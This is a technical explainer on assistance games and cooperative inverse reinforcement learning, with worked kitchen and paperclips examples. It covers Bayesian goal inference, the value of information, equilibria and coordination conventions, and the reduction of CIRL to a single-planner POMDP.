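# Solving the decision problem shared by a human and a machine, and when the machine should defer

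## The problem and the tools for analysing it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a machine that act in the same situation and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the human knows at the start. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use the model to study how a machine can help a person who has not spelled out what she wants, or cannot. The theory draws on planning under uncertainty and on game theory. Analysing an assistance game means finding a rule for how each party should act and calculating how much reward the two rules earn together. The same calculation helps determine when the machine should defer, that is, leave a choice to the human instead of acting on its own estimate of the goal.

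### Two cooks and one recipe

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato). The robot does not know which, and she cannot tell it in words. At every step, each cook adds one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish she wanted and 0 otherwise. One unit of bread and one of meat are safe to add, since both recipes need them. After that, a wrong guess ruins the meal, because no action removes an ingredient.

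Ordinary planning does not fit this case because a planning algorithm needs one reward function as its input, and the robot has two candidates. If the robot planned only for the likelier dish, it would ignore its best source of information, the other cook.

The robot could learn what she wants by watching her, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this approach. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function it infers from a person's morning routine will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the human's reward and having it learn what that reward is. The second, more fundamental flaw is that IRL assumes the person performs the task efficiently,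 as if no one were learning from her, and efficient performance is often a poor way to teach. A cook working alone who wants soup can start with bread, meat or tomatoes, since she needs them all. If she starts with bread, the robot learns almost nothing, and the little it learns suggests that she is making the sandwich. A cook who knew that the robot was trying to work out the dish would start with tomatoes.

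### Planning for one

A *state* describes everything about the world that matters for what happens next; in the kitchen it is the amount of each ingredient prepared so far. An *action* is what a party does in one step, such as adding a tomato. The *reward* is the number that scores the result, here 1 for the right dish. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by γ to the power *k*. With γ = 0.9, a soup that takes one cook four steps is worth 0.66 at the start, and a soup that two cooks finish in two steps is worth 0.81. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on what a party has seen, such as "add meat first, then copy whatever the human adds".

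The robot's *belief* is its current probability distribution over what it cannot observe. After each observation, the robot updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability of the observation under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, the robot might start with a probability of 0.7 that the cook wants a sandwich and 0.3 that the cook wants soup. If a cook who wants a sandwich starts with bread half the time, and a cook who wants soup does so a third of the time, then seeing bread gives weights of 0.35 and 0.10. After rescaling, the probability of the sandwich rises to 0.78.

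A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. It consists of states, actions, observations, rules for how states change and how observations arise, a reward function and a discount factor. The kitchen becomes a POMDP for the robot if the human picks her ingredients by a fixed rule that depends only on her dish and what is already on the counter. The dish is then a hidden part of the state, and her actions are the observations. The robot needs a *conditional plan*, which specifies its next action and its reply to everything the human may do afterwards. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the robot prepares meat first. If the human responds with bread, the robot adds a second slice; if she responds with tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes; if she responds with meat, it adds nothing.

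Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) built their theory on this idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, the journal version of earlier work. They called their model the hidden-goal Markov decision process. It includes the human's policy as a component, alongside the states and the reward, and that policy need not be a good one. The assistant watches her actions, updates its belief about her goal and acts to help. In one test, 12 graduate students walked a simulated grid to fetch an object while the assistant tried to open the right doors ahead of them. The assistant more than halved the number of actions they needed. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. An assistant can therefore help a good deal even when the model treats the human as part of the environment. But the model leaves out her reason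 to act differently because the assistant is learning from her. Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included that reason by making her a player who chooses her own policy, and they called the result *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL.

### Planning for two

Once the human plans as well, the kitchen is no longer a POMDP for the robot, because there is no fixed rule for her behaviour that could be written into the environment beforehand. Whether she should start with tomatoes depends on how the robot will respond, and how the robot should respond depends on the circumstances in which she would start with them.

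The general model for such problems is the *decentralised POMDP* (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share one reward but have different observations, as when one cook has read the order slip and the other has not. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP simple enough that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce it to a POMDP for a single planner.

A *best response* is the policy that gets the highest reward against a fixed policy of the other player. If the human starts with tomatoes whenever she wants soup and with bread whenever she wants a sandwich, the robot's best response is to take her first ingredient as a sign of which dish she wants. An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. The human's and robot's policies in this example form an equilibrium as long as starting with the signalling ingredient doesn't lower her reward. She then has no reason to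 change her signals while the robot reads them correctly, and the robot has no reason to change how it reads them. An equilibrium isn't necessarily the best pair of policies available, because the definition only rules out gains from one player changing policy alone.

### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple, ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot.

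| Component | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | Amounts of bread, meat and tomato prepared |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions of the human and of the machine | Add one unit of an ingredient, or do nothing |
| T(s′ given s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | Probability of the next state | The amounts rise by what the two have added |
| Θ | Possible values of the goal parameter θ, which only the human sees | Sandwich, soup |
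| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | Reward, the same number for both | 1 for the dish that θ names, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | Probability of each starting state and goal | Empty counter; sandwich 0.7, soup 0.3 |
| γ | Discount factor | 0.9 |

A starting state and a goal θ are first drawn at random from P₀, and the human sees the goal. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Both then receive the reward, each sees the other's action, and the world moves to its next state. Either policy may use the whole history of states and actions, and the human's may also use θ. The history that the machine's policy uses does not include rewards. If it did, the machine could often work out the goal from them.

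The order of moves differs between papers. Fern and colleagues have the human and the machine take turns. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at every step and the machine sees her action before it chooses its own. Anyone who works an example by hand has to settle the order first, because if both move at once, the machine can't respond to the human's signal until the next step.

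A policy pair has one score for both players, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The expectation is taken over goals as well as events in the world. In the kitchen example, a pair that always makes a perfect sandwich therefore scores 0.7 without discounting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) prove that some optimal policy pair depends on the past only through the current state and the machine's belief. The human's policy may therefore need to track that belief. For example, a cook can stop signalling once her helper has understood. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use a human policy that depends only on the state and the goal, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that this simplification loses nothing. The 2016 result is weaker, because it lets the human's policy depend on the machine's belief as well. The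 simplification is harmless for a human who does not adapt her signals, but it removes part of what set CIRL apart from the hidden-goal model.

### What the definition takes for granted

The model assumes that the human's goal stays fixed. It does not cover a cook who starts making soup and changes her mind halfway, and a machine that relies on the model will treat her later actions as further evidence about a single, constant goal.

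Both players know the prior P₀. The human can use P₀ and her own policy to compute the machine's belief at every step, which she must do to plan how her actions will change that belief. Knowing P₀ is a strong requirement for a real user, who seldom knows a machine's initial expectations about her.

The human and the machine in a CIRL game also share one reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for a worker who has his own desires. The machine has no separate goals that would require incentives or restraints, and if both players act optimally, anything that goes wrong comes from what the machine does not know.

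In a CIRL game, each player sees the world and the other's actions, so only θ is hidden. Researchers drop this assumption of full observation most readily. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only the human's actions.

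The true goal is also assumed to be in Θ, the list of possible goals. Fern and colleagues concede that their methods depend on knowing this list, and that it is unclear how a machine could learn it from observation, since it never sees a goal directly. They expect designers to write down a list that is incomplete but useful. The list can be very long. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft where θ is a complete plan of a house, which gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier studies had used about ten or fewer. Even a long list can omit the true goal, and a model of the goals or of the human that leaves out the truth is called a *misspecified model*.

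### The noisily rational human

To learn from the human's actions the machine needs a probability for each action under each goal. A model in which she never errs is brittle. If it gives some action probability zero under the soup goal, a single slip of her hand rules out soup for good. The usual remedy is the *noisily rational human*, who picks better actions more often but not always. In the common Boltzmann form the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

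P(a given s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and continuing well afterwards, if the goal is θ. The parameter β sets how rational the human is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action, or chooses with equal probability among the best if several tie.

The choice of β determines how much each action counts as evidence. Suppose a cook chooses between tomatoes and bread, and the ingredient that suits her dish has value 1 while the other has value 0. She takes the suitable one 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 95 per cent of the time with β = 3. If a machine starts with a probability of 0.3 that she is making soup and then sees her take tomatoes, it raises that probability to 0.54 with β = 1 and to 0.90 with β = 3. With β = 0, the probability stays at 0.3.

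The formula's results depend on how Q is defined and how actions are counted. Fern and colleagues compute Q for a person working alone, while Malik and colleagues compute it from the machine's own plan, so that an action gains value if it will prompt useful help. Counting matters because if bread can go in ten places on the counter and the model lists each as a separate action, bread gets ten shares of probability when it should get one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac merge equivalent actions to avoid this.

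The machine can fail to find the human's goal even when β is high. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a human and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point in the task, a person working alone towards shape A has only one good move, a block at the side. For shape B, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. In the limit of very large β, the robot assumes the human is perfectly rational and gives the side move probability 1 under A and one half under B. Any lower β makes the side move less likely under A and therefore weaker evidence for A. If the robot's initial belief in A is 0.3, the side move raises it to at most 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.46, so the robot still builds B. A block on top would convince it that the goal is B. The human has no move that gets A built whenever the robot's prior for A is below one third.

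Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related effect in simulation, where a human steered a robot across a grid to show it where the reward lay. The robot did best afterwards if it had assumed that the human was moderately rational. If it assumed too little rationality, it learned nothing from her path, and if it assumed too much, many different goals would have produced the same path.

### What an answer is worth

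The *value of information* is the expected reward from deciding after learning something, minus the expected reward from deciding now. Suppose the machine can serve one dish and gets a reward of 1 if it is the right one. It assigns probability 0.7 to the sandwich and 0.3 to the other dish. If it decides now, it serves the sandwich and expects a reward of 0.7. If it first gets a perfect answer from the human, it always serves the right dish and expects 1. The value of the answer is therefore 0.3, and the machine should ask only if the delay and the bother to the human reduce the reward by no more than that.

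Imperfect answers are worth less and can be worth nothing. If the reply names the right dish 80 per cent of the time, the machine follows it and gets an expected value of 0.8, a gain of 0.1. If the reply is right only 60 per cent of the time, the sandwich is still more likely after the reply "soup", by 0.28 to 0.18 before rescaling, so the machine serves the sandwich whatever the reply. The human's move in the block example is also worthless to the robot, which builds shape B after either move.

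The value is not negative in any of these cases, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of any agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a theorem in L. J. Savage's 1954 book.

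The argument is short. Write u(a, θ) for the reward of action a under goal θ, and e for a possible answer. An agent that decides now expects

maxₐ Σₑ Σ_θ P(θ, e) u(a, θ),

because the joint probabilities P(θ, e), summed over the answers, give back the prior P(θ). An agent that hears the answer first expects

Σₑ maxₐ Σ_θ P(θ, e) u(a, θ).

The only difference is where the maximum is taken. The uninformed agent has to pick one action for all answers, while the informed agent picks one for each. The informed agent can still pick the same action every time, so it cannot do worse. It does strictly better unless one action is best whatever the answer.

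Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, examine what the proof needs. The observation must be free, and making it must not affect the events on which the reward depends. The possible answers must also exclude one another. Even then, the guarantee holds only in expectation, so a particular answer can still mislead. To show why overlapping answers matter, Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with sixty positions and an observer who can judge the hand only to within one position. She may buy a bet on "odd" or on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells her that it is between 52 and 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so she buys "even" and loses. She loses in the same way at every position, so she would do better not to look. This happens because her possible pieces of evidence overlap and she cannot tell exactly which one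 she has. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this, but the case shows that the theorem has conditions.

In an assistance game, the most important condition of Good's theorem is that observing must change nothing else. If the human's policy is fixed, a machine that can watch her without using any resources does no worse in expectation by watching. But a human who plans may choose a different ingredient once she knows that the machine will interpret her choice as a message, so watching can change what the machine observes. Good's theorem applies to the machine's decision when the human's policy is held fixed, and doesn't predict which policy she will adopt.

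## Deciding what counts as a solution

Good's theorem assumes a fixed human policy, so anyone analysing an assistance game must first decide where that policy comes from. They can treat the human as part of the machine's environment, as someone who responds to the machine's plan by a fixed rule, or as a full player who chooses her own policy. They must then decide which pairs of human and machine policies count as a solution, because the usual definitions give different pairs, with rewards that can differ greatly.

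### The human as part of the environment

The simplest treatment is Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, in which the machine has to solve a POMDP, a kind of problem with many existing solvers. *More Than Irrational* (2025) takes the same approach to a user whose cognitive limits and beliefs are hidden from the assistant. The assistant sees the task and the user's actions, and weighs the benefits of stepping in against the drawbacks.

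Even here, the machine cannot plan as if it were doing the task itself. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies an assistant that can only make suggestions. The user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows her own policy. In the paper's example, she first chooses between left, which ends the task with a reward of 0.5, and right, which leads to a second choice where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best policy is to go right twice. Without advice, the user goes left, and she would pick at random if she reached the second choice.

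Suppose the assistant recommends the best policy for the task. With probability 1 − α, the user ignores the first suggestion and earns 0.5. With probability α, she reaches the second choice, where she goes right with probability α + (1 − α)/2, so that choice is worth α on average. Her expected reward is therefore

(1 − α)/2 + α²,

which is more than 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 0.25 she earns about 0.44, less than she would have earned alone, because the assistant has led her to a place where she needs advice that she mostly ignores.

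The remedy is to plan for what the user will do after hearing the suggestion. Dieckow and Murena replace the task's transition probabilities T with

α·T(s′ given s, a) + (1 − α)·Σ_b π_u(b given s)·T(s′ given s, b),

where a is the suggestion and π_u is the user's own policy. An ordinary planner can solve the modified problem. In the example, it suggests left at the start if α is below one half and right if α is above. Dieckow and Murena state that such advice never leaves the user worse off than no advice, provided that the assistant knows π_u and α. When α is constant, the reason is simple: the assistant could always suggest whatever she would have done anyway.

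In their simulations, users with likes and dislikes for certain landmarks crossed a grid to reach a target. They earned more with advice fitted to them than with task-optimal advice, especially when they seldom accepted suggestions. The assistant did worst when it greatly overestimated their willingness to accept. In the two-choice example, however, underestimating it does more harm. The user loses at most 0.06 if the assistant wrongly expects obedience, but gets 0.5 instead of 0.74 if it expects α = 0.25 when her α is 0.8. Which error is worse therefore depends on the task. All the users were simulated, so the size of the effect with real people is unknown.

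*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with treating the human as part of the assistant's environment, in software such as adaptive menus and email assistants. If the user changes her behaviour in response to the assistant, the assistant's environment changes too, and learning algorithms that assume a stable environment lose their guarantees. It also becomes hard to tell whether the user or the assistant earned the reward. For example, a bad autocorrect can look good because the typist has learned to work around it.

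### The human as a responder or a player

The second treatment lets the human's policy depend on the machine's. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the machine commits to a policy at the start of each episode. The human sees the policy and responds by a rule, which may be optimal or noisily rational. In one of the paper's test problems, a human steers a cart through a grid of locked doors to collect rewards, and the machine can unlock two of the four doors around the cart at each step. The human plans her route according to which doors the machine's policy unlocks.

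This treatment captures how she adapts and gives the machine a new way to learn. In simulations by Kleine Büning and colleagues, a machine that watched her respond to several different mazes estimated the rewards much better than one that watched her repeatedly in the same maze. However, the treatment assumes that the analyst has the right rule for her response. It also assumes that she knows the machine's whole policy before she acts, though few users of a real machine could describe its policy.

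The third treatment makes the human a full player, as in the CIRL game, so the analyst can explain why the human would teach the machine. But the computation is harder, and the analyst has to assume that the human plans and that the two players settle on the same pair of policies.

Gori and colleagues argue for using the two-player model at design time and a single-agent model when the assistant runs. Their general model is a partially observable stochastic game, which is a Dec-POMDP in which each agent may have its own reward. If the analyst fixes both policies, nothing remains to be solved and the game serves as a simulator. Fixing only one agent's policy leaves a single-agent problem for the other. In one of their examples, a user presses left or right to move a mouse cursor towards a target and errs with a small probability. The assistant keeps a belief about the target and chooses how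 far each press moves the cursor.

They define the best assistance as the assistant policy that earns the user the most reward, given her policy. This is a best response to a fixed human, so in practice the two-player model mainly provides a better account of that human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the CIRL game to a POMDP that also has a single planner, but that planner chooses the human's policy as well as the machine's.

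### Four solution concepts

When players have separate rewards, defining a solution requires deciding whose reward matters and how evenly the players should share. In an assistance game, the shared score J(πᴴ, πᴿ) settles both questions, and four solution concepts remain in use.

When the human's policy is given, the natural target is a *best response* to it. In an *equilibrium*, each player's policy is a best response to the other's. An *optimal policy pair* has the highest J of all pairs. Under *commitment*, also known as a Stackelberg solution, one player chooses and announces a policy, taking into account how the other will respond to it.

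Every optimal policy pair is an equilibrium. If one player could raise J by changing policy alone, the new pair would score higher than the optimal pair, which is impossible. An equilibrium need not be optimal, because there may be a better pair that the players can reach only if both change policy.

If one party commits first and the other responds perfectly, they can reach the optimum. Suppose the machine announces its half of an optimal pair. The human can respond with the other half, so her best response does at least as well as the optimal pair, and no pair does better. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove this for a known reward function, and the same argument works for the average over goals. It also works if the human commits first.

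When the human responds imperfectly, the machine's best commitment may earn less than the optimal pair of policies, and it is also harder to find. Suppose the human can take a good route worth 10 or a poor route worth 0, and the machine can commit to helping on the poor route, which raises its worth to 5. She chooses each route with a probability proportional to its worth. Without help, she always takes the good route and earns 10. With help, she takes the poor route a third of the time and earns 8.3 on average. But if she starts on the poor route, the help raises her earnings from 0 to 5. No single policy is therefore best from both starting points, and planning methods that work backwards state by state rely on there being one. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that this problem can arise with noisily rational humans in general, and they offer approximate algorithms.

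### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A human values a batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples at θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives paperclips. She acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine sees what she made and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The game then ends, with no discounting. The machine starts with a uniform belief over θ.

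This is an *apprenticeship* game, in which the human can show the machine something during a learning phase and the machine then works alone during a deployment phase. It is easiest to solve backward, starting from the deployment phase.

**The machine's decision.** Once the machine is on its own, it can learn nothing more about θ. Let *m* be the mean of θ under its belief. Since the value of a batch is linear in θ, the expected value of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is *mp* + (1 − *m*)*q*. The machine expects 90*m* from 90 paperclips, 90(1 − *m*) from 90 staples and 50 from 50 of each. It should make paperclips if *m* is above 5/9, staples if *m* is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

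Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper states that the machine's optimal policy in the deployment phase is the one that would be best if θ were certain to equal its mean. A machine that receives no further evidence about θ must behave the same way whatever θ is, so its behaviour produces one distribution of outcomes. Averaging the rewards of those outcomes over θ gives the same number as scoring them with the average reward function. If the reward is not linear in θ, the machine has to average the reward functions themselves, because plugging in the mean of θ can give a different result.

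Acting on the mean of θ can lead to a different choice than acting on its most likely value. Suppose the machine gives θ = 0.4 a probability of 0.6 and θ = 1 a probability of 0.4. If it acted on the most likely value, it would make 90 staples, which are worth 32.4 on average. The mean is 0.64, so the machine should make 90 paperclips, which are worth 57.6 on average.

The mean of θ is no longer enough if the machine can still learn. One machine might be certain that θ is 0.5, while another gives equal probability to 0 and 1. Both have the same mean, and both should make 50 of each if they must act now. If the human could first tell them the exact value, the first machine would still earn 50 and the second would earn 90.

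A human who ignores the machine makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this policy πᴱ, or demonstration by expert. After observing two paperclips, the machine can infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. After two staples, it makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, θ must be 0.5, so the machine makes 50 of each.

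Her preferred item is worth the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 0.75. She makes two and the machine makes 90, so the pair earns 92 × 0.75 = 69 on average.

**Her best response.** A human who knows how the machine will reply should count its output as well as her own.

| She makes | The machine makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
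| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

One of each is the best choice when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds when θ is in [41/92, 51/92], or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for example, making two staples earns her 1.02 and leads the machine to add 45.9, while making one of each earns her 1 and leads the machine to add 50. She gives up 0.02 from her own output to gain 4.1 from the machine's.

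Comparing the two policies at each value of θ gives the new average. At θ = 0.5 the better reply is worth 51 and the extreme replies are worth 46, a gain of 5. The gain falls in a straight line to zero at both ends of the interval, which is 10/92 wide. The gains therefore form a triangle with area ½ × 5 × 10/92 = 25/92, so the pair now earns an average of 69 + 25/92, or about 69.27.

The machine's best replies stay the same. It now infers from two paperclips that θ lies between 51/92 and 1, with a mean of 0.78, so it still makes 90 paperclips. One of each still gives a mean of 0.5. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

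She can signal too much. If she made one of each whenever θ lay between 1/3 and 2/3, the machine would reply in the same way and the pair would earn only 68.1, less than if she ignored the machine.

### What the example says about expert demonstrations

Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper states that in some apprenticeship games, the expert policy is not the human's best response to a machine that plays its own best response to the expert policy. In symbols, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert policy and br(π) is the best response to π. The paperclips game is one such game, which is enough to prove the theorem because it claims only that such games exist. If the machine already has all the information it can use, the human may have no reason to depart from expert behaviour.

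IRL is the machine's best response to a human who acts as an expert would when working alone, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break that assumption. In the paperclips game, the machine still responds correctly when this happens, although it wrongly infers that θ is exactly 0.5 if the human makes one paperclip and one staple.

The opposite mistake is also harmless in this game. A machine that expects a teacher and meets an expert gives the same three replies and earns 69. In a larger game, the two presumptions can lead to different replies, and the choice between them matters. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that some alignment researchers doubt whether a machine should presume that the human is teaching, because the machine may then depend more heavily on its model of her.

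The proof also depends on how the machine replies to one of each. An expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero, so the machine loses nothing in expectation whatever it replies. If it replied with 90 paperclips, making one of each would never give the human a higher reward than her expert choice, and their strategies would form an equilibrium worth 69. A little noise in her behaviour removes this equilibrium. If she sometimes makes one of each by mistake, and is equally likely to do so on either side of 0.5, the machine does strictly better by replying with 50 of each.

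### The coordination problem

The equilibrium worth 69.27 relies on the convention that the machine makes more of whatever the human made. The reverse convention also gives an equilibrium, though it looks perverse. Under it, two staples mean "make paperclips", two paperclips mean "make staples", and one of each still means 50 of each.

Under the reversed convention, making two staples earns a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ, and making two paperclips earns 90 − 88θ. Her best choice is one of each when θ lies in [39/88, 49/88], two staples above that interval and two paperclips below it. The machine therefore infers from two staples that θ is high, with a mean of 0.78, and makes 90 paperclips. If either player changed alone, the pair would earn less. Without the middle option, the pair would earn 2 + 88 × 0.75 = 68 on average. The middle option adds 25/88, which raises the average to about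 68.28. The reversed pair earns about one unit less than the first pair because she signals with the item she values less.

Now suppose the human follows the first convention and the machine follows the reversed one. With probability 10/92 she makes one of each, and the pair earns 51. Otherwise, she makes two of her preferred item and the machine makes 90 of the other, and the pair earns about 21.6 on average. The overall average is about 24.8.

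| Human | Machine | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| First convention | First convention | 69.27 |
| Acts as if alone | First convention | 69 |
| Reversed convention | Reversed convention | 68.28 |
| Acts as if alone | Always makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
| First convention | Reversed convention | 24.8 |
| Reversed convention | First convention | 23.9 |

Each player in the mismatched pairs follows one half of a sound equilibrium, but they earn less than half of what they would if the machine ignored the human and made 50 of each.

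The two conventions are among six ways to match the machine's three outputs one to one with the human's three actions. All six are equilibria once she responds to them, and the other four earn about 69.0 or 68.5. The first convention, worth 69.27, is the best of the six. Any other set of replies leaves out at least one output. If the machine never makes 50 of each, the human and machine can earn at most 69, and if it never makes 90 of one of the items, they earn less than 61. The first convention is therefore the optimal policy pair.

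Players can aim for a unique optimum, but not every game has one. If the human's own items were worth nothing and served only as signals, all six conventions would earn 67.8, so the players could not use the rewards to choose between them. There would also be an equilibrium worth 50 in which she chose at random and the machine ignored her. These strategies are not an equilibrium in the original game, because her items have value and she would rather make the ones she wants.

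Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that finding an optimal policy pair is not the same as "solving" the game. They describe the pair as the best that the human and the machine can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. The calculation assumes that someone can program both players, and nobody can program the human, though they suggest that the result could help to train people as teachers. They leave open how two independent players come to use matching policies. In later work, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the players reason about each other for a few rounds, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let them learn from repeated play and measure success against the best joint policy in hindsight.

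A machine can protect itself by being unsure of the convention, but it then loses much of what it could learn from the human's action. If it gives the first and the reversed convention equal probability, its mean for θ stays at about one half after she makes two paperclips, so it makes 50 of each whatever she does. If she is using the first convention, the pair earns about 51.5. The machine must be about 60 per cent sure that she is using the first convention before it does better by following her lead.

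## Computing the best joint plan exactly

Finding the optimal policy pair in the paperclips game took only a little arithmetic, because each player acted once. In longer games, the number of possible pairs quickly grows too large to list. Choosing both policies in advance avoids mismatched conventions, but the analyst still needs a method for finding the best pair. Finding it is one of the hardest problems in planning when two agents share a reward but have different observations. It is easier in a CIRL game because only the human has private information, and that information never changes.

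### The cost of the general problem

In one example, two agents each have two actions and receive one of two observations after each step. A policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations. A three-step policy has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 policies and there are 16,384 pairs. A five-step policy has 31 entries, so there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

A single agent also has an enormous number of policies, but a planner can find the best one without listing them all. The agent's belief summarises everything it has seen, so the planner can work backwards from the last step and treat histories alike if they lead to the same belief. Two agents with different observations have no such shared summary. The first agent's best action depends on what the second will do, which depends on observations that the first never saw.

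*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that the general problem is harder than planning for one agent. Its results concern games with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. A problem is *complete* for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

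| Problem | What the agents see | Complexity | Worst-case time for exact methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | One agent sees the whole state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| POMDP | One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Exponential |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents have different observations | NEXP-complete | Most likely doubly exponential |

NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NEXP-complete problem. Researchers believe the same of POMDPs but have not proved it.

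The proof turns a puzzle about floor tiles into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle specifies some types of tile, rules about which types may lie side by side, and a floor of *n* by *n* cells. The task is to decide whether any arrangement obeys all the rules. In the game, the environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its cell without knowing the other's. They lose 1 if the tiles break a rule, or if the two cells are the same and the tiles differ. They can be sure of losing nothing only if both policies contain the same complete and correct floor plan. Twenty binary digits are enough to specify the size of a floor with about a trillion cells, so a short description of the game can require an enormous policy.

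This construction requires two agents who each have private information. The machine in a CIRL game has none, so the proof does not apply.

### An imagined coordinator

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to use the information that agents have in common. In its introductory example, two agents see the same binary signal, and each also sees a private one. Each then chooses between two actions. A policy picks an action for each of the four combinations of signals an agent might see, so each agent has 16 policies and there are 256 pairs.

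An imaginary coordinator sees only the shared signal and gives each agent a rule for turning its private signal into an action. Each agent has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared signal. The coordinator can find the best pair for each value separately, which takes 32 evaluations instead of 256.

The method also works over many steps, as long as the agents never forget what they have shared. At each step, the coordinator uses the shared history to choose a rule for each agent. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and everything the agents know privately. Since there is one planner with one stream of observations, the problem is a POMDP.

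The agents do not need a real coordinator, because its choices depend only on information they both have. Each agent can do the same calculation and follow its own part of the result. Any pair of policies can also serve as a strategy for the coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem is equivalent to the agents' original problem, so the best strategy for the coordinator gives an optimal policy pair.

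Some Dec-POMDPs are still hard to solve this way. If the agents share very little, the coordinator's hidden state has to include their private histories, and the number of possible histories multiplies at every step.

### The CIRL game as a problem for one planner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the method to the CIRL game. Both players see the state and all past actions, so the coordinator does too. The human's only private information is her goal, θ. Her rule is therefore a *decision rule* δ, a table that lists her current action for each possible goal. The machine has no private information, so its rule is just an action.

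| Part of the POMDP | In a CIRL game | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | A state of the world and a goal, from S × Θ | The amounts prepared and the dish she wants |
| Action | A decision rule for the human and an action for the machine | She adds bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, while the machine adds bread |
| Observation | The human's action | The ingredient she added |
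| Reward | The shared reward | 1 for the right dish |

After each human action aᴴ, the coordinator updates its belief *b* about the goal. It keeps the probability of every goal for which δ(θ) = aᴴ, sets the others to zero and rescales. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.7 for the sandwich and uses the decision rule in the table. If the human adds tomatoes, the probability of soup rises to 1. If the rule had assigned bread to both dishes, the probability of the sandwich would have stayed at 0.7 after she added it. The coordinator's choice of decision rule therefore affects how much her action reveals about the goal.

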